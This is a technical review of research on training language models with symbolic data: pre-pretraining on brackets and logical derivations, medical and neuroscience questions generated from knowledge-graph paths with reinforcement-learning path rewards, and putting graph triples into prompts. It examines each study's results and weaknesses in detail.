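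Guaranteeing that outputs obey a rule requires a separate program that checks each one while the system is in use and corrects or rejects any that break the rule. Marra and colleagues call this shielding when it restricts what an agent may do. The program guarantees only that outputs obey the rule as written. Although it would reject an output that labels a photograph as a beagle but not as a dog, it would always accept the digit network's three zeros, because they satisfy the rule.

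## Training on formal derivations before language

The random facts in FLD×2 improved Llama 3.1 although they said nothing true about the world. By then, however, Llama 3.1 had already trained on an enormous amount of text. Other researchers use symbolic data at the opposite end of training, before the network has processed a single sentence. They call this first stage pre-pretraining, and it usually works like this:

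1. A program generates sequences of symbols, such as brackets, numbers or logical formulas, according to fixed rules.
2. A network with random weights learns to predict the symbols, just as a language model learns to predict words.
3. The researchers discard the two parts of the network that depend on the symbol vocabulary: the table with a vector for each symbol, and the output layer that scores each symbol as a possible next one. They attach new, random versions sized for a natural language and keep the inner layers.
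4. The network trains on ordinary text, with all its weights free to change.

The inner layers can't have learned any facts about dogs or capitals, because the sequences contain none. They may have learned a useful computation, such as looking back for an earlier symbol that matches the current one. The programs that generate the sequences are short, but a network with limited computation can still learn a lot from their output, as the work on epiplexity showed.

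### Brackets

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) proposed that a good first-stage language needs two properties. It should have nested dependencies like those in human sentences, and this type of network should be able to learn its rule reliably, even for sequences longer than those in training. They compared four artificial languages:

| Language | Example | Rule |
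|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | Every bracket closes |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | Several kinds of bracket close in the right order |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | Several kinds of bracket all close, but pairs may cross |
| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

The team trained a 160-million-parameter model on one of these languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Unlike most later studies, they kept all the weights between stages, including the symbol vectors. The crossing brackets led to the lowest prediction error on English, and about 30 million tokens of them were enough. Training on brackets for much longer made the model worse at English. Copying didn't help at any length of training, and random strings made the model worse.

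The rule itself seems to matter. Hu and colleagues generated imitation strings that matched the bracket language's frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but didn't follow its rule. Training on any of the three imitations helped less than training on the real brackets. The network also reused what it had learned from the brackets. The researchers identified the half of its attention heads (the units that let one word draw on another) that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model did much better with only those heads than with a random half.

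In the largest test, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to match one trained on text alone (1.10 billion, including brackets, instead of 1.63 billion).

### Sorting, merging and removing duplicates

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried a wider range of symbolic data, including examples of lists being sorted, merged, reversed and stripped of duplicates. They began with tiny two-layer networks. In one test, the network had to retrieve one of 30 labelled values. Accuracy was 11% without a first stage of training and 98% after a first stage on nested brackets. It fell to 10% when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each bracket sequence, which kept the symbols but destroyed their structure.

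The wrong exercise could do harm. Practice at merging lists reduced accuracy at sorting from 83% to 17%.

Jiang and colleagues then measured how much ordinary data a first stage could save. The small models below have 12 layers and, for text and code, 124 million parameters.

| Ordinary data | Model | Symbolic tokens | Share of ordinary data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Small | 2.1 million | 55% |
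| Code | Small | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics | Small | 10.4 million | 86% |
| Web text | 1.3 billion parameters | 82 million | 66% |
| Code | 1.3 billion parameters | 82 million | 75% |

Just 2.1 million symbolic tokens, equal to 0.1–0.3% of the ordinary data, were enough to improve the small models in all three domains. At 1.3 billion parameters, the first stage lowered perplexity on web text by about 5%, from 28.8 to 27.3. That improvement is modest, but it saves billions of tokens because a model late in training needs a great deal of extra text for a gain of that size.

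For web text, the small models did best when the researchers kept only the feed-forward layers from the first stage and reset the attention layers. These models then needed only 42% of the text. Researchers generally believe that feed-forward layers store a model's facts, so it is puzzling that data without facts improved them. Jiang and colleagues leave this question open.

### Generating derivations from 247 rules

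Brackets and sorting each exercise a narrow skill. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) argue that logical derivations are closer to language because they combine variables, relations and words like "all" and "some" over long stretches. A derivation is a list of formulas, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier formulas by a rule.

Their library has 247 rules, which they call schemata. Of these, 49 come from propositional logic, 77 from term logic (Aristotle's logic of statements like "all A are B") and 121 from first-order logic. One of the term-logic schemata is that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. The Rex example used this rule to conclude that beagles are mammals.

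The program builds each derivation backwards from its conclusion. In one of their examples, the goal is Q ∨ P, where ∨ means "or". A rule called constructive dilemma has a conclusion of this form, so the program replaces the goal with the rule's three premises: G → Q, F → P and G ∨ F, where → means "if … then". It can then expand any of these in the same way. For instance, G → Q follows from G → H and H → Q, which gives this tree:

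```
Q ∨ P
├── G → Q
│   ├── G → H
│   └── H → Q
├── F → P
└── G ∨ F
```

The four formulas at the ends of the branches become the premises. Reading from the branches back to the root gives a proof with two steps, and each step becomes a training example:

- From the four premises and the goal, the network must produce G → Q.
- From the same input with G → Q added, it must produce Q ∨ P.

The loss counts only the step the network has to produce. Real trees have up to ten expansions, and the program favours the rules it has used least. It also makes five versions of each tree with different letters, so the network can't rely on particular symbols.

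The proofs are valid but can be very roundabout. In one printed sample, the first six of the ten steps lead back to a premise, and five of the ten repeat a formula already in the input. So part of the exercise is finding the right earlier formula and copying it.

### Results after 100 billion tokens

Cheng and colleagues trained four copies of a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One copy trained only on this text. Each of the other three first trained on about 2.6 to 2.8 billion tokens of one other kind of data: derivations, brackets like those of Hu and colleagues, or three list procedures from Jiang and colleagues.

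| First stage | Accuracy on 17 tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 11.18 |
| List procedures | 76.8 | 11.09 |
| Brackets | 80.3 | 11.07 |
| Derivations | 87.4 | 11.07 |

The tasks are simple, such as giving the plural of "child" or working out who received the apples in a short story. The model that started with derivations reached 80% accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first stage. Its perplexity was no better than that of the model that started with brackets, and both improved on ordinary training by only 1%. All four models did about equally well on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. The case for logic in particular therefore depends on the 17 tasks and on what the researchers found inside the network.

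### Layer similarity and effective rank

To compare the models' internal representations, Cheng and colleagues ran 15,000 texts through each model and recorded every layer's vector for the last token of each text. Let X_i be the table of vectors from layer i, with one row per text and the average row subtracted. The similarity of two layers, known as centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_i, X_j) = \frac{\lVert X_i^\top X_j \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_i^\top X_i \rVert_F \; \lVert X_j^\top X_j \rVert_F}$$

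where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is close to 1 if texts with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other, even when the individual numbers are quite different. It is 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

In all four models, the layers gradually formed groups during training, with high similarity within each group and lower similarity between groups. The groups were clearest in the model that had started with derivations, and its middle layers differed most from those of the ordinary model.

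Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors really use. A layer here has 1,024 numbers, but its vectors may vary mostly along a few directions. If p_k is the share of the variance along direction k, then the version called RankMe is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

RankMe, a measure of effective rank, is 4 when the variance is spread equally over four directions and about 1.2 when 97% of it is in one direction and 1% is in each of the other three. Late in training, the derivation model had the lowest effective rank of the four models.

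Cheng and colleagues describe this as a more compact and efficient organization. But a low rank could also mean that the network has lost useful distinctions, so they tested whether the compact model still worked after they removed some of its weights.

### Removing weights

A pruning method called Wanda gives each weight a score,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \lVert X_j \rVert$$

which is the size of the weight multiplied by the overall strength of the input it acts on. It then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1 scores 0.5 and goes before a weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 10, which scores 1.

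With about a third of its weights removed, the derivation model did as well on the 17 tasks as the complete ordinary model. Much of that is because it scored ten points higher before any weights were removed, so each model's loss relative to its own score is more informative. With 40% of the weights removed, the derivation model lost 14.4% of its score, compared with 22.0% for the bracket model, 24.7% for the model with no first stage and 31.6% for the list-procedure model. The derivation model's perplexity also rose least. The first stage therefore had a lasting effect on how well the network tolerates losing weights, at least in this one set of training runs.

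### How solid the comparison is

The 17 tasks come from a set of 130, and Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of the three pre-pretrained models reached 80% on it. This selection favours pre-pretraining, because a task on which only the ordinary model reached 80% would have been dropped. Ten of the 17 tasks also have 26 questions or fewer, including two with six questions and one with a single question. If every task counts equally in the average, answering that single question correctly adds 5.9 points to a model's average, more than half of the ten-point gap between derivations and ordinary training.

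The researchers trained each model in full only once. They repeated the first 10 billion tokens with three random seeds and found almost the same pattern of layer similarity each time, but this doesn't show how much the task scores vary.

The rival first stages may also have performed below their best. List procedures did no better than ordinary training on the tasks, although Jiang and colleagues had found clear gains from them. One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues used 2.75 billion tokens, about 1,300 times the 2.1 million that Jiang and colleagues used with small models. Their bracket stage was also more than 80 times as long as the one that worked best for Hu and colleagues, who had found that too much bracket training does harm. Giving every method the same number of tokens may have suited the derivations and overtrained the others.

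The sequences also differed in length. Derivations could run to 2,048 tokens, the same length as the text sequences used later, while brackets and list procedures stopped at 128. The derivation model therefore had much more practice at finding information far back in a sequence. The study did not include brackets of up to 2,048 tokens, which would have tested whether this practice explained the results. It also did not include derivations with false steps, in the same format and of the same length, which would have tested whether valid logic mattered.

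### Logic or long-range retrieval

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. Aletras worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The team trained models with up to seven billion parameters and compared several first stages of training at three billion.

One of these used cellular automata, as the epiplexity experiments did. Dan Lee and colleagues had introduced a version in which a small random neural network serves as the rule for updating a grid of cells. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), they found that data from these automata, which involves no logic or nesting, worked better as a first stage of training than either of two collections of ordinary text.

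The table shows the change from ordinary training, averaged over four mixtures of training text. The benchmark average covers ten tests of reading, science and common sense. The last column is the change in prediction error when a list of nouns appears a second time in a passage, so a negative number is an improvement.

| First stage | Benchmark average (points) | Error on a repeated list |
|---|---|---|
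| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | +0.587 |
| Extra ordinary text | +0.2 | −0.021 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a first stage helps when it trains the network to retrieve something from a specific earlier position. To close a bracket, the network has to find the one that opened it, and to update a cell, it has to find the same cell in the previous state. But to remove duplicates, it only has to track which symbols have appeared. Better grammar does not explain the benefit well, because scores on the grammar test BLiMP did not rise and fall with the benchmark average.

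The contrast depends heavily on one failed exercise. Removing duplicates helped in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, and the first stage here lasted about a billion tokens, so overtraining may again be part of the reason.

Still, the retrieval account fits the derivations well. At each step, the network must find the right formulas among the premises and earlier steps, and often copy one exactly. Logic could contribute something more, since training on brackets also requires retrieval but led to scores seven points lower on Cheng and colleagues' tasks. The difference in length could also explain that gap.

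### Larger models and equal computing budgets

The gains from brackets persisted at larger scale in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. With one of the text mixtures, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model reached 62.0 after 84 billion. The first stage used about 1% of the computation for a full run of 100 billion tokens. At seven billion parameters the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but positive at every checkpoint they compared.

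In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They gave each method the same total computing budget, so computation used on symbols left less for text. They tested brackets, cellular automata and a task of looking up declared values, with models of up to 881 million parameters and up to 50 billion tokens. No symbolic first stage lowered the final prediction error on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them was a better use of the budget than training on symbols. A few symbolic first stages raised benchmark scores at the smallest budget, but a first stage of ordinary web text raised them about as much.

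Some earlier gains may have come from a weak baseline. Stern and colleagues repeated one of the cellular-automata experiments and at first found that pre-pretraining improved perplexity by 5.4%. But when they reduced the standard deviation of the randomly initialized word vectors from 1 to 0.02, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the pre-pretrained model no longer had any advantage. They also cite Riazhskykh and colleagues, who replicated the bracket result under the original conditions but not consistently with other model sizes, languages and tokenization methods.

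Training on symbols first did help when text was scarce and the computation for that stage was added to the normal budget. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models trained first on either brackets or cellular automata outperformed the best model trained without that stage. The advantage had disappeared by one billion tokens.

The models also forgot what they had learned from the symbolic data. Their error on it began to rise as soon as the training text changed to English. Mixing the symbolic data in throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the models' English. The forgetting is hard to reconcile with the lasting changes that Cheng and colleagues measured. But a network could lose its ability to predict brackets and still keep some of the mechanisms it used to predict them, as the experiment with attention heads suggests.

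The two larger studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly measured benchmark performance and added the first stage to a full run on text, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured prediction error within a fixed budget. The extra computation was too small to explain a saving of 21 billion tokens, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not try other starting weights, so a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap. Stern and colleagues did not test models as large as three billion parameters. Neither team included logical derivations, so the 87.4% result still depends on one small model and 17 short tasks.

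## Knowledge graph paths as reasoning exercises and rewards

Some researchers try to give networks both facts about the world and practice in combining them, using questions built from paths, which are chains of triples in which each triple shares an entity with the next. Logical derivations contain no such facts, and single triples give no practice in combining them. Most of the work described here comes from Niraj Jha's group at Princeton University, whose small models have beaten much larger ones on medical and neuroscience questions generated from paths.

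### From a path to a training example

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, used a graph of 9,958 medical concepts and 44,561 links. It combines a drug database with part of the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. One of their training examples comes from this path:

- (Au-Kline syndrome, may cause, blepharoptosis)
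- (Turner syndrome, may cause, blepharoptosis)
- (Turner syndrome, may cause, cubitus valgus)

Blepharoptosis is drooping of the eyelids, and cubitus valgus is a forearm that angles outward at the elbow more than usual. The full pipeline has six steps:

1. **Sample a path.** A program picks a starting concept with probability proportional to 1/(f + 1), where f is the number of times it has already used that concept. It then follows random links to new concepts until the path has one, two or three links. Here it starts at Au-Kline syndrome and follows the second link backwards.
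2. **Write a question.** Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the path and writes a case history with four options, whose answer should depend on the whole path. In this one, a 16-year-old girl has drooping eyelids, mild developmental delay and slightly unusual facial features. The question is which other finding is most likely, and the correct option is an increased angle at the elbows.
3. **Add a reasoning trace.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, receives the question and the path and writes an explanation that leads to the answer. It concludes that the girl probably has Turner syndrome and argues against the other options.
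4. **Filter.** Two language models check the answer and the trace against the path, and the program keeps the example only if both approve.
5. **Fine-tune.** The model in training learns to produce the trace and the answer from the question alone.
6. **Apply reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers to further questions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Dedhia and colleagues only proposed this step, and later studies carried it out.

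The finished example depends only loosely on its path. Au-Kline syndrome appears in neither the question nor the trace, so the path's first link is unused. Another option, a webbed neck and short stature, also fits Turner syndrome. Gemini chose between the two options on the basis that the elbow sign occurs in over half of patients and a webbed neck in perhaps 25–50%. Those figures are not in the path, so the filter should have rejected the trace.

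The path is also not a proof. Dedhia and colleagues left out the graph's "subtype" links to avoid testing recall of the classification, but those are the links a reasoner can chain to infer new facts. "May cause" links can't be chained this way. For example, the fact that two syndromes share a symptom implies nothing about the elbows of people with Au-Kline syndrome. The questions therefore teach asserted facts and plausible connections between them, not inferred knowledge in the strict sense.

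### Results in medicine

Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on 24,000 of these examples. They tested it on ICD-Bench, 3,675 questions that they generated from paths of two to five links in the same graph. No training question had exactly the same path as a test question, but individual links could appear in both.

The trained model beat other open models, including the original QwQ-32B, by 10–20 points. It also beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these had one attempt at each question, while the open models could take a majority vote over up to 16. As with EntiGraph, the trained model outscored the model that wrote its training text, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini was given the path when it wrote the traces and not when it was tested. The trained model had also been trained on thousands of questions by the same writer as the test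 questions.

The best evidence that the paths matter comes from a comparison of three training sets. Each had 8,000 questions, the same writer and the same computing budget, so none of these can explain the differences in results. Training on questions with three links worked much better than training on questions with one, and a mixture of lengths worked better still. Tripling the number of questions in the mixture added less. However, ICD-Bench has no one-link questions, so the three-link training set was also more like the test.

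The gains were much smaller on medical benchmarks that other groups built. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for a single answer and then for a majority vote.

| Test | QwQ-32B | After graph training | QwQ-32B, vote | After graph training, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 85.6 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 71.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
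| MMLU (medical subjects) | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

With voting, scores change by between -1.7 and +1.6 points. Dedhia and colleagues argue that these exams mostly test recall, while ICD-Bench tests reasoning. They may be right, but a model that had become much better at medical reasoning should have improved on a licensing exam made up largely of case histories.

A Princeton senior thesis, *One Hop at a Time* (2026), reports a much larger gain on MedQA. It expanded the graph to 45,746 concepts and 702,290 links and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 116,859 questions. Accuracy rose by 31.9 points on MedQA and 9.7 on ICD-Bench. Strangely, the gain was about three times as large on MedQA, an outside exam, as on ICD-Bench, the group's own benchmark. Perhaps the original model was losing marks on MedQA for reasons other than lack of knowledge, such as unfinished or badly formatted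 answers. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less.

### A reward for naming the facts

Reinforcement learning usually rewards correct final answers. As *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) points out, such a reward may not distinguish a model that reasons along the path from one that exploits patterns in the options. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, therefore added a reward for mentioning the entities on the path. Let T(r) be the set of terms in the model's reasoning r, and T(P) the entities on the path P. Then

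$$\mathrm{coverage}(r, P) = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

and the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \phi \cdot \min\left(1.2 \cdot \mathrm{coverage}(r, P) + 0.3\,h,\; 1.5\right)$$

Here R_answer is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The term h is 1 if the reasoning mentions at least two of the entities and 0 otherwise, and φ reduces the reward for repetitive text.

Gemini's trace for the Turner question would score only moderately well. It mentions Turner syndrome and cubitus valgus, but it uses "ptosis" where the graph has "blepharoptosis", and it never mentions Au-Kline syndrome. If only whole names count, coverage is 2/4, the path reward is 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the total is 1.0.

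A model that lists all four names but picks the wrong option scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a model that picks the correct option without using any of the names scores 0.1. The formula also doesn't account for how the reasoning connects the entities, so "Turner syndrome never causes cubitus valgus" scores the same as the true statement.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If the answers in a group have mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of answer i is

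$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Kansal and Jha generated only two answers per question, so the advantages are equal and opposite no matter how far apart the rewards are, and only the order of the two scores matters. In the example above, training would favour the wrong answer with the four names.

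### How much the path reward added

Kansal and Jha fine-tuned models on 19,660 questions and used another 5,000 for reinforcement learning. They compared rewards on Qwen3 8B, another Alibaba model, with these results on ICD-Bench:

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9 |
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one | 79.5 |
| 0.1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one | 79.5 |
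| Path only | 79.3 |
| Path, plus 1 or 0 for the answer | 68.0 |
| Path, plus 0.1 or −1 for the answer | 82.2 |
| Four rewards combined | 55.2 |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained by the best version, and adding the path reward produced the other 2.7. This extra gain is hard to trust because the path reward caused a large loss when the answer reward was changed slightly, and the study gives only one result for each setting. When Kansal and Jha skipped fine-tuning, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy at all three data sizes they tried.

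The path reward worked well by itself, which Kansal and Jha take as evidence that the graph can guide a model's reasoning. But the last entity on a path is usually the correct answer, as cubitus valgus is in the Turner question. Rewarding the model for mentioning that entity also teaches it which answer is correct.

Another difference is that fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, while reinforcement learning updated the whole network. When Kansal and Jha limited reinforcement learning to the added weights, accuracy was 66.8%, lower than with fine-tuning alone. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the whole network on the same 5,000 questions.

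### From short paths to longer ones

Training on short paths also improved accuracy on longer ones. Kansal and Jha applied the best recipe to Qwen3 14B, using only paths of one to three links. Reinforcement learning raised the model's overall accuracy from 76.0% to 83.6%. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on four-link questions and by 11.1 points on five-link questions, where it was highest, at 89.3%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models from late 2025, scored lower overall and did no better on longer paths.

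Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned a general method of combining facts. But accuracy should fall as paths get longer if each link is a separate step that can go wrong. Dedhia and colleagues had already found no meaningful correlation between path length and the original model's success at answering questions.

One of the five-link questions suggests why. A 17-year-old girl with bone cancer is having trouble eating during chemotherapy, and her doctor is considering a treatment to build muscle. The path runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model answers correctly without mentioning either. It chooses the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids, and needs to know little more than that one fact to do so. The number of links is the length of the program's walk through the graph, but a solver may need far fewer steps.

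Kansal and Jha also checked whether the model had memorized parts of the test paths. Most test questions shared at least one link with a training question, but accuracy showed no clear trend as the overlap grew. It was 82.0% on questions with no shared links and 78.4% on the 1% of questions that shared a chain of three. Memorized chains therefore don't explain the gains. The result also counts against the idea that the model benefited from learning particular facts, since that should have made questions using those facts easier. By contrast, *One Hop at a Time* found larger gains on three-link questions when the path contained a familiar link.

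### A graph from one textbook

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, built a graph from a single textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*. A language model used a fixed list of 40 relations to extract triples from short passages, and two other models had to judge each triple correct. A small network called GraphMERT then proposed more triples that fitted the pattern of the graph, which the same two models checked. The final graph had 19,755 triples.

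Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions and reasoning traces from paths in the knowledge graph. Stephen and Jha fine-tuned Qwen3 14B on about 39,000 questions with one or two links, then applied reinforcement learning on another 5,000 questions with two links. They also fixed the reward so that naming the right entities could no longer make up for a wrong answer. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and the path reward, capped at 0.8, applied only when the answer was correct.

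The test had 1,000 questions of each length, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Three links | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 9.2 of the 11.4 points gained. Stephen and Jha attribute the other 2.2 to the path reward, but they did not test a reward for correct answers alone. In the medical study, that simpler reward had produced most of the benefit.

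Stephen and Jha describe the model's expertise as coming from one textbook, but Qwen3 already answered 78.1% of the questions correctly, and Gemini could draw on its own knowledge when it wrote the traces. The trained model's reasoning also doesn't always follow the graph. They present one answer as an example of reasoning along a path from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, but the printed reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum and mostly rules out the other options.

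The graph's contribution remains unknown because the study did not compare it with the raw data, which here is the textbook. The researchers could have done so by training the same model on the book itself, or on 44,000 questions that Gemini wrote directly from the book's passages.

### Answers alone and answers with traces

*Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* (Kappagantula, Hassantabar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the travel company Expedia, tested the value of the traces more directly. It used an expert-built graph of cancellation policies. In one part of the graph, a customer complains about a broken television and the hotel offers an alternative. If the customer refuses, the path continues through compensation and may end in a refund.

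The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 2,764 questions, one to give only the answer and the other to write out the path first. Each question had one to three correct options, and a response counted as correct only if it selected all of them and no others.

| Training | All 888 questions (%) | One correct option (%) | Two correct options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 24.8 | 12.9 |
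| Answers only | 66.0 | 76.6 | 20.9 |
| Answers and traces | 82.4 | 93.3 | 35.0 |

The traces added 16.4 points. They follow the graph's paths exactly, and the study does not report that a stronger model wrote them, so the gain is less likely than in the Princeton studies to come from a teacher's extra knowledge. But only the second model could write out its reasoning before answering, which helps language models combine facts whatever they were trained on. Qwen3-4B can also produce its own reasoning, so training a third copy on its own successful reasoning would have shown whether the graph's traces were better.

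All 888 test questions came from the same graph as the training questions. The program wrote several versions of a question from each path, and Kappagantula and colleagues don't say whether they kept those versions together when they split the data, so some test questions may be close copies of training questions. Using the same graph is reasonable for a company that wants a model to know its own policies, but the results don't show that the model became better at reasoning about anything else.

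### Whether the graph is what helps

None of the four main studies compared its graph questions with the source text or with an equal number of ordinary questions.

| Study | Closest comparison | Writer of the traces | Test from the same graph | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedhia and colleagues | Shorter paths | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Four, with small and mixed changes |
| Kansal and Jha | Reward for answers only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | None |
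| Stephen and Jha | Fine-tuning only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | None |
| Kappagantula and colleagues | Answers without traces | No stronger model named | Yes | None |

In the Princeton studies, Gemini's contribution is large compared with the graph's. The medical traces average about 1,100 tokens, so 24,000 of them contain roughly 26 million tokens of Gemini's explanations, built on a graph of fewer than 45,000 links. To test what the graph adds, researchers could have Gemini write the same number of questions and traces on the same topics without any paths. *MedReason* (2025) is a convenient starting point because it uses existing medical questions and needs graph paths only to guide the traces. Researchers could have one model write traces for those questions with and without the paths, then compare the models trained on each set.

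Other evidence suggests that much of the benefit could come from practice in combining facts, even if the facts are false. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on program-generated questions about a fictional world. The models became significantly better at answering questions about the real world, although none of the fictional facts were true of it. If medical questions built from a scrambled graph also improved scores on real medical exams, the graph's accuracy would matter less than the practice it provides.

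## Putting symbolic knowledge in the prompt

Training on graph questions gives a model both facts and practice in combining them, so it is hard to tell which helped. Prompts are easier to study because researchers can change the facts without changing the model. Choosing which facts to put in the prompt is the difficulty. In WebQSP, a standard set of questions about well-known entities, more than a quarter of the questions involve entities with over 1,000 triples, and most of those triples are irrelevant to the question.

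### Choosing triples by similarity

Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, describe a simple method called KAPING. For the question "Who is the author of *Lady Susan*?" it works like this:

1. Match the name "Lady Susan" to its entry in the knowledge graph.
2. Collect every triple that contains this entry.
3. Write each triple as text, such as "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)".
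4. Use an existing embedding model to turn the question and the written triples into vectors, and keep the ten triples closest to the question.
5. Put these triples above the question, under a line that introduces them as relevant facts.

The experiments tested this on eleven models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent on WebQSP, with triples from two graphs, and on Mintaka, a set of more complex questions.

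| Facts in the prompt | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55 | 32.85 | 26.16 |
| Facts the model wrote itself | 22.67 | 26.42 | 22.41 |
| Random triples about the same entities | 37.22 | 38.27 | 28.22 |
| Triples chosen by KAPING | 47.94 | 50.69 | 32.27 |

The chosen triples beat the random ones by 4 to 12 points, so their content mattered, whereas the content of the facts attached to ERNIE and K-BERT did not. The random triples here also helped, probably because they were about the right entities and, on WebQSP, a set of ten included the answer nearly a quarter of the time.

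GPT-3, the largest model tested with KAPING, gained the least. Its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 73.9% on WebQSP with Freebase, but only from 67.6% to 69.6% on WebQSP with Wikidata and from 56.3% to 56.9% on Mintaka. Current models have learned far more facts than GPT-3 had, so triples about famous people and books should add even less for them. Triples should help more when the facts are recent, obscure or private to a company.

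Poor retrieval can be worse than no retrieval. When the ten triples did not include the answer, a smaller version of GPT-3 did worse than it had with no facts. On Mintaka, the ten triples included the answer only about 25% of the time. The main experiments also took the entities from the test's own labels, and when a program had to find them instead, the gain for one 11-billion-parameter model fell from 5.8 points to 3.4.

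A model that relies on its prompt will also repeat the prompt's mistakes. GPT-3 first wrote that the musician Alex Chilton died in a car accident in 1979. With the right triples in the prompt, it answered that he died in New Orleans in 2010. When Baek and colleagues changed the place in the triples to Los Angeles, the model gave Los Angeles.

Written triples also take up space in the prompt. In *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025), a separate network compresses an entity's triples into a few vectors and inserts them next to the entity's name, while the language model's weights stay frozen. A single vector helped GPT-2 recall facts more than written triples did, with 130 times fewer input tokens. But *ConceptFormer* tested only the smallest GPT-2, and larger models are much better at using written triples.

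### Following links over several steps

KAPING searches only the triples that contain an entity from the question. On Mintaka, these are enough to answer 40% of the questions. Adding triples one step further away would raise this to 62%, but KAPING would then have many more triples to rank.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, let the language model choose which links to follow. One of their examples asks for the majority party in the country where Canberra is:

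1. The model picks out the starting entity, Canberra.
2. A program lists all the relations that Canberra has in the graph, and the model keeps the three most promising, such as "capital of".
3. The program looks up the entities at the other end of these links, and the model again keeps the best three.
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new entities.

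If the model still lacks enough information after three rounds, it answers from memory. Answering a question takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model, where N is the number of paths and D is the number of rounds. With three paths and three rounds, the maximum is 22 calls.

The graph in the example had no link for "majority party". The model followed the graph to Australia and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and supplied his party from memory. An ordinary database query would have failed there, but nobody can trace the last step of the model's answer back to the graph.

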